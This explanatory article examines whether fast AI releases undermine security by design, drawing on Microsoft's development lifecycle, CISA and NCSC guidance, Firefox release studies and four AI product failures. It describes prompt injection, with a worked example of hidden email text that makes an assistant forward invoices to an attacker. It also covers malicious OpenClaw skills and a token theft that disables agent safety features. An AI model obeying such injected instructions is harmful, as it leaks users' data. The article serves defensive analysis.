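# Security by design and the speed of AI releases: the evidence and the proposals for governing pace

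## What security by design asks for, and what counts as a rushed release

Security by design means planning, building and checking a product's protection while making the product, instead of adding it after release. Software engineers have developed the idea over about fifty years. It is more urgent now because AI companies release new models and features every few weeks, and careful security work takes time. Engineers, companies and governments disagree about whether companies can do that work at this pace, and about who should set the pace if they can't.

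A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner does not allow. For example, a login page might let a stranger in when they type a certain string of characters. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it normally issues a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw, which users then have to install. A *CVE* is a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal systems and infrastructure such as the power grid, advises against judging how secure a product is by counting its CVEs. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), CISA and nine partners warn that a high count can also be a sign of healthy testing, because people who look harder find more flaws.

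### Secure design and secure defaults

CISA and its partners define a secure-by-design product as one built to protect reasonably well against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies expect such products to still have vulnerabilities, but they hope to remove whole families of flaws, since a large share of vulnerabilities comes from a small number of root causes. Some programming languages, for example, prevent most of the mistakes in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A company that switches to one of those languages eliminates thousands of potential bugs without having to find them.

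*Secure by default* is a narrower demand. The product should resist common attacks out of the box, with the important protections already switched on at no extra charge. CISA compares this to seatbelts, which every new car includes.

Both demands stem from a complaint that makers shipped products, waited for flaws to surface, and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. The agencies want manufacturers to put security ahead of features and speed to market. They concede that this may raise development costs, but expect lower maintenance and patching costs in the long run. Microsoft, writing with IBM about AI products, claims that companies with mature security practices often ship *faster*, because they avoid expensive rework. It gives no figures, and it sells security services. The claim is plausible for design mistakes, which cost more to fix the later they are found, but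 less plausible for a final independent review, which takes time however well the earlier work went.

### The usual steps, in order

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) is the clearest early account of the process. It describes how Microsoft reorganised its software development around security. Other companies follow much the same sequence under different names.

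Security by design starts with *threat modelling*. The team lists what the software has to protect and every way someone could reach it, estimates how likely harm is, and picks a countermeasure for each threat. For an email program, the things to protect would include stored messages and the user's password, and the routes to them would include every incoming attachment. Microsoft's central security team ranked this step above all the others. Bug counts understate its value because much of its benefit comes from preventing bugs.

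The designers then plan the *architecture*, the overall structure. They decide which components security depends on, give each part only the access it needs, and switch off features that few people use. They also keep a record of the *attack surface*, everything an attacker could get at, so that they notice when it grows.

Then developers write the code, and other developers review it. Automated tools scan for known error patterns, and "fuzzing" tools feed the program malformed input to see what breaks. The tools miss some flaws, so Microsoft still required people to read the code.

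Testing continues once the software is functionally complete. Microsoft held a "security push" at this stage, a further round of review and testing of the finished version, including old code carried over unchanged from earlier releases.

The release decision rests on a Final Security Review by a team independent of the developers. Microsoft held this review two to six months before the software was complete, by which time hardly any changes except security fixes could remain. A major review includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but Lipner and Howard insist that nobody should rely on this to make software secure. If the testers find many holes, the earlier steps failed, and the right response is to redo those steps instead of patching the holes and shipping, even though the delay comes when it is most expensive for the company.

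After release, the team turns to *patching*. It investigates reports of new flaws, issues fixes, and asks how each flaw got through so that it can change the process.

Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft developed with most of the process in place, needed fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000, which Microsoft developed without it. The newer system's web server needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that is off by default. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it was too early to claim proof. Microsoft was evaluating its own process on small samples, and the number of bulletins depends partly on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Still, Microsoft reported improvement in three separate products, which is better evidence than exists for most security advice.

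### From 1975 to the guidance of 2026

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out design principles that engineers still cite. One is least privilege, which means every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Another is fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Microsoft's process adopted both almost unchanged.

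Microsoft added an organisation to enforce them. According to Microsoft, it launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002, as malicious software spread among newly connected home computers, and the Security Development Lifecycle became an integral part of its development process in 2004. The company first did its security work in short, concentrated pushes, and later spread that work over the whole life of a project.

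CISA launched a public campaign for security by design in April 2023. That October it published a second edition of its guidance, which ZwillGen's *Secure by Design* (2023) describes as the product of a listening tour and work with seventeen US and international agencies. CISA also invited software companies to sign a voluntary pledge, and about 300 had signed by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties on manufacturers.

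In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and agencies from sixteen other countries published security-by-design guidance for AI, the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The guidelines cover four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They say that security is often a secondary consideration when development moves quickly, "as is the case with AI", and that AI developers should expect a lot of technical debt, meaning engineering shortcuts that have to be fixed later. Two of the recommendations bear directly on release speed. Companies should release a system only after a security evaluation, which might include benchmarks and *red teaming*, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses. Companies should also treat major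 updates like new versions, because a change to the data, the model or the prompts can alter how a system behaves.

CISA, the US agency behind the campaign, has since shrunk. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead the campaign, announced their resignations in April 2025. The agency's acting director, Bridget Bean, said in a statement reported by Cybersecurity Dive that its approach would "evolve" while its commitment to the principles stayed the same. By May 2026, CISA had undergone sweeping cuts to staff and funding, and Axios judged in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that it was at its weakest just as AI models were becoming capable hackers. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the new task force did not include CISA, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with the operators of critical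 infrastructure.

The agency has kept publishing guidance, though. In May 2026 it joined Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in issuing advice on AI agents. The same month, CISA and the G7 countries described what an "ingredients list" for AI software should contain, so that buyers can see which components they depend on. The list is not mandatory, as ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software 'ingredients list'* (2026) notes. In the summer CISA published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies. It advises them to evaluate "open source" AI systems differently from other open-source software, and to automate patching where possible because AI tools are helping people discover more vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, 2026). AI companies can ignore all of this advice without breaking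 any rule.

### What changes when the product contains a trained model

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules and a reviewer can read them. An AI model is instead a very large collection of numbers that a training process has adjusted to fit data, and nobody can predict its behaviour by reading its code. Code review is central to Microsoft's process, but it reveals little about the model, which is the most important part of the product.

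The model is also only one part of the product, which includes conventional software such as the login system, the filters, the memory of past conversations and the company's standing instructions to the model. Many products now also let the model use tools, such as web search, an email account or a program that runs code. Engineers call a system an *agent* when it plans and acts through such tools without a person approving each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint advice from May, treats each of these components as another opening for attackers. It also says that agents, unlike ordinary software, can combine tools in sequences that nobody foresaw and may behave differently when tested. The agencies conclude that the risks are difficult to assess fully before deployment, and they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive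 tasks.

This is awkward for security by design, because a company can carry out every check on an agent and still know less about it than it would about a web server after the same effort.

*Prompt injection* shows the difficulty best. An attacker hides text in material an AI system reads, and the text makes the system follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white letters on a white background to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The user can't see the instruction, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request and may act on it. If it does, and the assistant can send email, the attacker gets the invoices without stealing a password or finding a bug in anyone's code.

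The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, a measure CISA lists, which keep what the user typed separate from the commands. Language models have no such separation. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published on 8 December 2025, calls them "inherently confusable". Computer Weekly's report on the post, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, relays the agency's view that prompt injection may be worse and harder to counter than SQL injection.

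The NCSC advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to use ordinary, predictable code to limit what the system can do when that happens. The worst case to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. An assistant that can read mail but not send anything might still write a misleading summary, but it could not forward the user's invoices. Microsoft made a similar choice with many of its first Copilot assistants. Brandon Dixon, an AI strategist at the company, told a 2024 security conference covered by TechInformed that they mostly had "read-only" functions. A company has to make that choice at the design stage, because no patch removes prompt injection the way one removes a coding error, and customers who have come to rely on an assistant to send their email will be unhappy to lose that feature.

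### Three things that "fast" can mean

At the same conference, Larry Clinton, head of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, summed up the case against haste as "Speed kills." The slogan conflates three different things.

The speed of a release can refer to three things: how often new versions of a product reach users (*release cadence*), the time between finishing a version and releasing it (turnaround), and skipped work. A release is *rushed* only in the third sense, when the company skipped, shortened or left unfinished security work that it had planned or that people would normally expect.

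A release is rushed when a company skips security checks to meet a deadline, however often it releases. Suppose one company makes small updates to its product every Monday. Tools scan each change as developers write it, a second developer reads it, the tests run, and someone with the authority to refuse signs it off. These updates aren't rushed, even though each may take only hours to release. Suppose another company releases once a year, but this year the project is late and managers cancel the final security review to make the date of a trade fair. That release is rushed. A law allowing one release a year would permit it while blocking most of the first company's updates.

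Turnaround is harder to judge. A short turnaround does no harm if the checks ran during development, but it does when a check needs the finished product. Microsoft's Final Security Review needed a stable version and months of lead time, and nobody can fully test a trained model's behavior until training ends. AI products depend heavily on these late checks, so a short turnaround is more worrying for an AI product than for a website, though it doesn't by itself show that the release was rushed.

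The words "normally expect" are also a weak point in the definition of a rushed release. Without them, a company could escape the charge by planning no security work at all, but they depend on an established norm. Microsoft's developers had a written one. In the 2023 guidelines for AI developers, the NCSC and its partners ask for "appropriate and effective" evaluation but don't specify required tests or a number of days. Two informed people can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a company rushed an AI launch.

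The pace of releases, by contrast, is easy to observe. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days later. Anthropic released three models in eight weeks: Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The products change more often than these dates show, since a company can rewrite a model's standing instructions at any time without renaming it.

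Launch dates don't show how much testing each model received. A company can work on several models at once, so it could launch them a month apart and still spend several months checking each one. Frequent releases also don't automatically make software less secure, a question researchers have studied in the Firefox browser. Much of the public argument about rushed AI is about how often companies release models, probably because outsiders see launch dates but almost never see a cancelled review.

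## Whether frequent releases make ordinary software less secure

The best evidence comes from Firefox, because Mozilla, the non-profit that makes it, changed its release schedule abruptly and then ran a fast edition and a slow one side by side. Until 2011, users waited about a year for a major new version. From version 5, released that June, they got one every six weeks. Mozilla made the change partly because Google was already releasing new versions of Chrome that often and drawing users away, according to *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015). Companies and universities couldn't retest their systems every six weeks, so Mozilla gave them an Extended Support Release, which stays the same for about a year apart from fixes for serious flaws.

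Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but the new code in each one went through six weeks of development, six of stabilisation and six of beta testing. Ordinary users therefore got a feature about twelve weeks after it was finished.

### Two editions of one browser

In *Moving Targets* (2014), Clark, Collis and colleagues studied how Firefox's rapid releases affected security. They reasoned that if shipping new code quickly was dangerous, the fast edition should have more vulnerabilities than the slow one, most of them should be in the new code, and people should find them sooner. They collected the publicly reported Firefox vulnerabilities up to version 20, released in April 2013, and worked out which versions each one affected.

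An average release of the fast edition added 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so about a tenth of the browser changed every 42 days. An average update to the slow edition added 4,700 lines. Yet over the same period, 420 vulnerabilities affected the slow edition while the affected version was still the latest, and the fast edition had the same 420 plus 45 others. Only 5 of those 45 had come in with a new version and become public while that version was current.

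So people who stayed on the slow edition to avoid the risks of new code avoided about a tenth of the known flaws, but waited up to a year for new protections. Mozilla engineer Jesse Ruderman gave an example of such a protection in *Rapid releases and security* (2011). Firefox 3.6 introduced frame poisoning, which made many crashes in the page-layout code impossible to exploit. Ruderman pointed out that changes like this go deep into the architecture and are hard to add to an old version.

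Clark and colleagues compared code that kept changing with code that had stopped changing, rather than the six-week release method with the old year-long one. Mozilla made the slow edition by freezing a snapshot of a fast release (first version 10, then version 17), so some of the shared flaws may have come in with earlier fast releases.

Clark and colleagues compared vulnerability disclosures in the two years before Firefox switched to six-week releases with those in the two years after. The average rose from 22 vulnerabilities every six weeks to 30, though the count ranged from none in some periods to more than 70 in one. They don't blame the new code for the increase. On average, three quarters of the flaws affecting a six-week release were in code that predated the switch, and another 22% were in code from earlier six-week releases. This is a good reason to doubt that the new schedule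 filled Firefox with easily found flaws, but it doesn't explain why disclosures rose. More people may have been looking for flaws, or looking with better tools, and these data can't separate those possibilities from an effect of the new schedule.

### Why new code might be hard to attack

Clark and colleagues think attackers need time to learn. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to understand the surrounding code well enough to notice it, then build an attack that works reliably. When the product changes, some of that knowledge becomes outdated. Clark and others had noticed in earlier work that new software often has a "honeymoon", a period before anyone reports the first vulnerability, after which reports come faster. If so, a browser that changes a tenth of its code every six weeks gets a new honeymoon for that tenth each time.

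Clark and colleagues argue that reusing old code can do more harm than good to security, because attackers know it too. This differs from usual practice, since software engineers normally prefer to reuse old, well-tried code.

The learning period is plausible, but the 5-out-of-45 figure is weak evidence for it. A new Firefox release may look quiet because testers have already removed the flaws that an attacker would find quickly. According to Khomh and colleagues, about 100,000 people use Mozilla's earliest test version, a million use the next and ten million use the beta, before the finished browser goes to 100 million or more. Those testers have months to find the obvious mistakes. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied more than 31,000 security reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind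 Chrome, and looked at how often two people independently found the same flaw. They concluded that flaws are easier to find in development versions than in finished ones, and that people tend to find and fix the easy ones during development.

Another figure from Clark and colleagues fits poorly with a long honeymoon. Across all the fast releases they studied, 41.5% of the flaws known to have originated in fast-release code became public while the version that introduced them was still current. They correctly describe this as "fewer than half", but it is a large share to find in six weeks. The true share is surely lower, since their data stop in 2013 and omit any flaws found later.

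### Disclosed flaws and existing flaws

These are all counts of disclosed flaws, meaning flaws that somebody found and reported. Users would like to know how many flaws the code contains, including those that nobody has found yet or that an attacker is keeping secret. Nobody can count all of these directly, but researchers can trace fixed flaws back to the changes that introduced them.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open-source projects, estimating lifetimes where no exact record existed. In Firefox, the median vulnerability stayed in the code for 1,082 days, which is almost three years, or about 25 six-week releases. Frequent releases do little to disrupt attackers if most flaws carry over from one version to the next.

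They also found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which is what one would expect if each remaining flaw had the same chance of being found on any given day. With an average lifetime of *L* days, the share of flaws that people find and fix within *t* days is then

1 − e^(−*t*/*L*).

For Firefox, *L* is about 1,339 days, so setting *t* to 42 gives about 3%. Even if attackers needed no learning period, only around 3% of the flaws in a new version would be found during its six weeks as the current release, so a count taken in that time will make almost any new version look safe.

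The exact share depends on how researchers date the introduction of a flaw. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues put the median lifetime of a Firefox flaw at only 308 days. They assumed each flaw was introduced at the latest plausible date, and they dated anything older than Firefox 4 to that version's release in March 2011. With that median, the same formula gives roughly 9%, which still leaves more than 90% of flaws undiscovered during the six weeks.

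New code is probably less secure than old code, per line. Google (2024) combined these lifetime estimates with its own experience of Android and Chromium, and calculated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Alexopoulos and colleagues likewise found that vulnerable code is younger on average than the code around it. This conflicts with the Firefox counts less than it seems to. Even if new code is riskier per line, most of the flaws disclosed in a given month can be in old code, because there is so much of it and flaws take years to surface.

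But this argument is about how much new code a company writes, not how often it releases it. A team that writes two million lines a year can ship them in one batch or in nine. The yearly batch will contain much the same mistakes, unless the schedule changes how carefully people work, and the last lines added will be just as new. The slower schedule does give someone else time to find the earlier mistakes first. Users of Firefox's slow edition got that benefit because millions of people were using the fast one. If everybody had waited, fewer people would have been there to find the flaws.

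A company can also make new code safer without writing less of it. Around 2019, Android's developers began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Google reports that the number of these vulnerabilities fell too. Google is describing its own product and was making other security improvements at the same time. Still, the result fits what we would expect from the lifetimes of vulnerabilities, with old flaws gradually disappearing as people fix them and fewer new ones being added.

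The results for Firefox are more mixed. Shi and colleagues examined 1,630 of its vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, a period of frequent releases. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code mostly fell as Mozilla repaired the code it had inherited, but the density in newly added code varied from release to release without clearly improving. Such studies always slightly undercount vulnerabilities in the latest versions, because people haven't found them all yet. Still, if frequent releases had been steadily damaging Firefox's security, nine years of data should show some sign of it.

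The same paper found that OpenBSD, an operating system with a new version every six months, had about a tenth as many vulnerabilities per line of code as Firefox. This difference should not be credited to OpenBSD's slower schedule, because it is a different kind of program and attackers can exploit almost every Firefox flaw remotely, for example by luring someone to a malicious website.

### Ten thousand packages

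Firefox is only one product, but *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks* (Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) examines 10,000 random packages from Maven, a system programmers use to share software components. Most packages rely on other packages, called *dependencies*. If a payroll program uses somebody else's package to read spreadsheets, a vulnerability in that package may make the payroll program vulnerable too.

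Packages that released new versions more often tended to have fewer CVEs in their dependencies, with a correlation of −0.4977 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no linear relationship). Packages with fewer than two releases a year averaged about 20 known vulnerabilities in their dependencies, while those with more than ten averaged fewer than 5. Frequent releasers also tended to use more up-to-date dependencies, though that correlation was a little weaker, at −0.42.

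This finding favors frequent releases, but it covers only inherited flaws, which come in with other people's code. The study doesn't count the mistakes that a package's own developers made. A team that released every Friday with the latest spreadsheet reader could score very well even if each release added a new security hole to its own payroll code.

The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Shafin and colleagues favour the explanation that releasing often gives a team more chances to replace an old dependency with a repaired one. But a well-staffed team is likely both to release often and to maintain its dependencies, while an abandoned package gets neither new releases nor maintenance. The age of the releases may matter too. The data are a snapshot from August 2024, so people have had nine years to find flaws in the versions used by a package that stopped releasing in 2015. A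 correlation of about −0.5 also means that release speed accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation between packages. Shafin and colleagues mention organisational policies and limited resources as influences they didn't measure.

The practical lesson is probably right anyway. A company can't give its users a repaired component without releasing something.

### What a schedule does to the people working to it

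Ruderman thought in 2011 that six-week releases had helped Firefox's security overall, and his reasons were mostly about deadlines. Developers who miss a release wait only six weeks for the next one instead of a year, so they feel less pressure to add "half-baked features" at the last moment. The security team no longer faces twenty reviews in one month, and it meets less resistance when it wants to hold a feature back.

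Nightingale, then Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, described the same change in a blog post after the first on-time six-week release. Engineers who didn't fully understand a piece of code had started to say, "let's back it out and I'll catch the next train."

Both men worked for Mozilla, and Nightingale was defending a change that had annoyed many users. The mechanism is still convincing because it depends on a disadvantage that anyone can see. It also depends on management letting unfinished work wait for the next release. If every release has a promised headline feature, a team on a six-week schedule faces a deadline crisis with each one.

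Khomh and colleagues tested whether quality suffered by comparing crash reports and bug records for Firefox versions from 2010 and 2011, before and after the switch to faster releases. Allowing for how long each version was in use, they found no significant difference in the number of bugs that surfaced after release or in the number of crashes per day. Developers fixed bugs faster under the new schedule, but they fixed a smaller proportion of them and pushed the harder ones into later versions. The fast versions also crashed sooner, typically after running for six minutes, compared with eleven for the older versions.

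It isn't clear how much of this came from the schedule. One of the two Mozilla engineers who answered the researchers' questions said that several other big projects, including work on memory use and crashes, had started at about the same time. The other suspected problems in combining the work of many separate teams. Some crashes come from memory errors that an attacker could exploit, but a crash is not itself a vulnerability. The habit of postponing hard bugs should worry a security team more, because it can leave a difficult security flaw unfixed for a long time.

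A fix can also be finished quickly but reach users late. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found that Firefox prioritized the backlog of finished fixes under its old release cycle, but prioritized fixes from the current cycle after switching to faster releases. They warned that fast cycles may be no "silver bullet" for getting finished fixes to users.

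For projects that already release often, releasing even faster may not change much. Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, studied 420 such open-source projects, with a median of 10 days between releases. They found no significant link between release interval and how quickly developers fixed bugs or what share they fixed. The study covered ordinary bugs, not security flaws in particular, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each shortening of the cycle makes software worse.

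### When a change skips the queue

A Mozilla developer can ask to move an urgent patch straight into a later release stage, a practice called *uplift*. The patch loses six weeks of testing for each stage it skips. Uplift is the closest thing to a rushed release in the Firefox research.

In *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017) examined 7,267 uplift requests from two years of Firefox development. About 8% of the uplifted patches introduced a *regression*, breaking something that had worked before. Patches for crashes and security flaws were among those that often caused regressions. This at first surprised the release managers, who decide on uplift requests. They then guessed that the urgency of the fixes had lowered their quality.

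We can't tell whether 8% is high, because the study gives no figure for patches that went through the normal stages. Urgent patches also tend to deal with difficult problems, and managers probably give the hardest bugs to their best developers. As one release manager put it, "if you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign." This practice would explain why experienced developers wrote more of the faulty patches than the researchers expected.

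The fault rate was also slightly lower for patches that went directly into the public release (7.9%) than for those that went into the first stabilisation stage (8.8%), even though the direct patches had less time for testing. Mozilla applies stricter rules the closer a patch gets to the public, which may have made up for the shorter testing. Patch size mattered much more. In the public release, the median faulty patch had 108 lines and the median clean one had 27. A company that has to hurry can therefore reduce its risk by rushing only small changes. An 8% chance of breaking something is usually worth taking to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

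Frequent, regular releases remove one reason to rush, but developers still hurry to finish features before each deadline. Castelluccio and colleagues describe a study of Linux and Chrome in which Rahman and Rigby found a burst of changes just before each new version entered stabilisation. Experienced developers could even add changes directly to the version being stabilised. Castelluccio and colleagues also cite a study of 50 popular computer games, in which those with fast release cycles had a higher proportion of urgent updates.

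### How far this carries over to AI products

For the conventional parts of an AI product, such as the login system or the code that stores conversations, the Firefox results apply about as well as they do to any other web software. But Mozilla had thousands of automated tests, a security team, millions of volunteer testers and a programme that had paid outsiders for vulnerabilities since 2004. Khomh and colleagues concluded that heavy automation and a stable release process are essential for anyone switching to fast releases. Jansen and colleagues noted that the benefits had been shown for mature projects with large communities, such as Firefox, and that nobody knew whether they extended to other kinds of project. A large AI developer may have resources comparable to Mozilla's. A start-up with twelve employees that connects a chatbot to its customers' email can quickly adopt Mozilla's release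 schedule, but it can't quickly match Mozilla's testing and security resources.

The comparison with Firefox does not fit AI models themselves well. Each Firefox release changed about a tenth of the code, and the rest became safer as it aged and people repaired it. A company that trains a new model from scratch replaces the whole model. If it retires each model after a year, no model lasts long enough to gain the security that older code appears to gain. Prompt injection resembles the flaws that both editions of Firefox shared, because a new model inherits the weakness however long the company waits to release it.

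The gap between disclosed and existing flaws is probably also wider for AI. Anyone can read Firefox's code and old bug reports, but outsiders can't inspect a closed model that way, and even its developers can't review it like code. If only a few percent of a browser's new flaws surface in the first six weeks, few reported flaws in the first month after launch is very little evidence that an AI product is secure.

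When Clark and colleagues proposed the learning period in 2014, attackers had to get to know hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar lines of code themselves. They can now have an AI model read the code, so developers releasing a product today should count on much less protection from its unfamiliarity than Firefox may have had in 2012. For prompt injection, there may be hardly any learning period, since the attacker doesn't need the code and can try last month's hidden text on the new version on launch day.

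Developers can use the same tools, and with closed software they can read the code first. That makes checks before release more valuable than they used to be, and skipping them riskier. Open-source projects don't have this head start. Ruderman worried in 2011 that Mozilla's security fixes sat in a public repository for 12 to 18 weeks before reaching most users, long enough for an attacker to study a fix and work out the flaw behind it. He suggested keeping such fixes private until three weeks before a release, but even three weeks would give an attacker with a capable AI model a long time to do this.

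## What went wrong in AI products that shipped early

Critics of fast AI releases often say the resulting security failures were predictable, which is easy to say afterwards because most flaws look obvious once found. The claim is meaningful only if a competent reviewer would have identified the flaw before release, and the best evidence for that is a warning already written by then. Four cases have enough of a public record to check: the social network Moltbook, the AI company DeepSeek, Microsoft's Recall feature and the AI agent OpenClaw.

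### Two open databases

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened to the public on 28 January 2026, according to AI CERTS's *Wiz Reveals Moltbook Database Security Breach, 1.5M Keys Exposed*, and became famous within days. Its founder announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and had an AI build it.

Three days after the launch of Moltbook, a site whose readers are AI agents, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed it as ordinary users would. Within minutes they found that anyone could read and change its entire production database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists the exposed data, including 1.5 million tokens that let agents log in, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other services, such as OpenAI's. An attacker could also have rewritten any post to send prompt injections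 to thousands of agents.

Wiz traced the whole failure to one access-control setting that Moltbook hadn't turned on. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosting service whose customers' web pages normally contain a key that any visitor can see. That key is harmless if the customer has turned on the setting, which enforces rules about which data each visitor may read or change.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last fix was in place at 01:00, a little over three hours later. The repair took four rounds because Wiz kept finding more that was exposed. Even a quick repair could not protect any data someone had already copied.

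If outsiders could find the hole in minutes, a founder who knew to look could have closed it without delaying the launch by more than a day. There is no sign that he cancelled a security review; more likely, he never planned one. The release was still rushed, because the missing rules were a standard precaution.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made an even simpler mistake a year earlier by leaving one of its databases on the open internet with no password. Wiz found it after a search that again took minutes. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* dates the discovery to January 2025. The logs went back to 6 January, so if they started when the database went online, it was open for less than four weeks. Wiz says DeepSeek secured it "promptly" but doesn't say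 how long that took.

Wiz connects the DeepSeek exposure to the rapid adoption of AI, but offers no evidence that DeepSeek hurried anything. The open database stored internal logs and wasn't part of the model DeepSeek had just released. The people who should have protected it may have been busy with the launch, or someone may have forgotten to secure it, which also happens at companies that aren't launching anything.

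Both security failures were very predictable. Following the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults would have kept both databases safe. There is little reason to blame speed except in Moltbook's case.

### Recall, which Microsoft withdrew in time

Microsoft's Recall regularly saves screenshots so that users can search for anything that appeared on their screens. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers, and planned to release a preview broadly on 18 June. In the original design, Recall was on by default and stored most of its data unencrypted, according to a history by the blogger Voss. The researcher Hagenah then published TotalRecall, a tool for extracting the data.

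On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft said it would first give Recall to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. It later set that test for October, then postponed it again (Microsoft, 2024). The testers got Recall on 22 November (Microsoft, *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders*, 2024), and the general release followed in April 2025, ten months late.

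Microsoft used the time to change Recall's architecture and make the feature opt-in. David Weston, its head of operating system security, told Windows Central that sensitive data was now "always encrypted". Recall keeps that data in an isolated part of the system and unlocks it only after the user signs in with Windows Hello, which uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) adds that users can pause Recall from an on-screen icon and delete anything it has saved.

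Writing a threat model would have revealed the original problem right away, because the data to protect was a searchable record of everything on a user's screen, including bank statements and private messages. Microsoft had been telling its own developers to write threat models for about twenty years.

The evidence of haste comes from Microsoft. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) says the company will wait for feedback from Insiders before the wider release, "as we typically do", but the original plan was to skip that step. However, the June version was only going to be a preview, and outsiders don't know what internal reviews took place. Microsoft's security staff may have objected and been overruled.

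Recall was a near miss, because its first design was never broadly released. It is also the only one of the four cases that shows the effect of a long delay. The extra ten months produced a much better design but did not end the dispute over its security. A new version of the extraction tool appeared in March 2026, and in April Weston insisted that what it did was "not a bypass" of the protections.

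Moltbook's founder fixed his site in an evening because the mistake was a setting, while Microsoft needed most of a year because its mistake was in the product's design. People who say a company can always patch later are usually thinking of mistakes like Moltbook's.

### OpenClaw, which became popular before anyone had secured it

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. It can manage a calendar, answer email, browse the web and run programs. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, as O'Reilly recounts. It became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January.

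Willison (2026) dates the first code to 25 November and counts 10,000 changes from 600 contributors by 15 February, an average of about 120 changes a day over 82 days.

The first flaw to get wide attention could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw user's computer after a single click on a malicious link. It combined a leaked login token with a missing check on where a connection came from, according to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). An attacker could also use the stolen token to switch off OpenClaw's safety features. depthfirst, a security company, found the flaw with an automated code audit, and someone else had also reported it. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and a fix released on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*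 mentions no confirmed widespread attacks.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) categorizes 470 security advisories (formal notices of flaws) from the eleven weeks between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still adding fixes for the first batch.

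It is hard to say how many people were at risk. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites other people's estimates of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 30,000 of them with serious security risks and more than 15,000 open to a known attack. A reachable installation is not necessarily vulnerable. In the 2026 talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger objects that some of the most alarming scores assume a setup that hardly anyone uses or that the instructions advise against.

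OpenClaw's "skills", extensions that anyone could publish on a marketplace called ClawHub, brought a different problem. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then available and found that 341 (12%) were malicious, nearly all of them from a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, though their share had fallen to about 8%. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher early estimate of about 17% from another firm. It also points out that skills were not isolated from the agent's own powers, so whoever wrote a skill could do anything the agent could.

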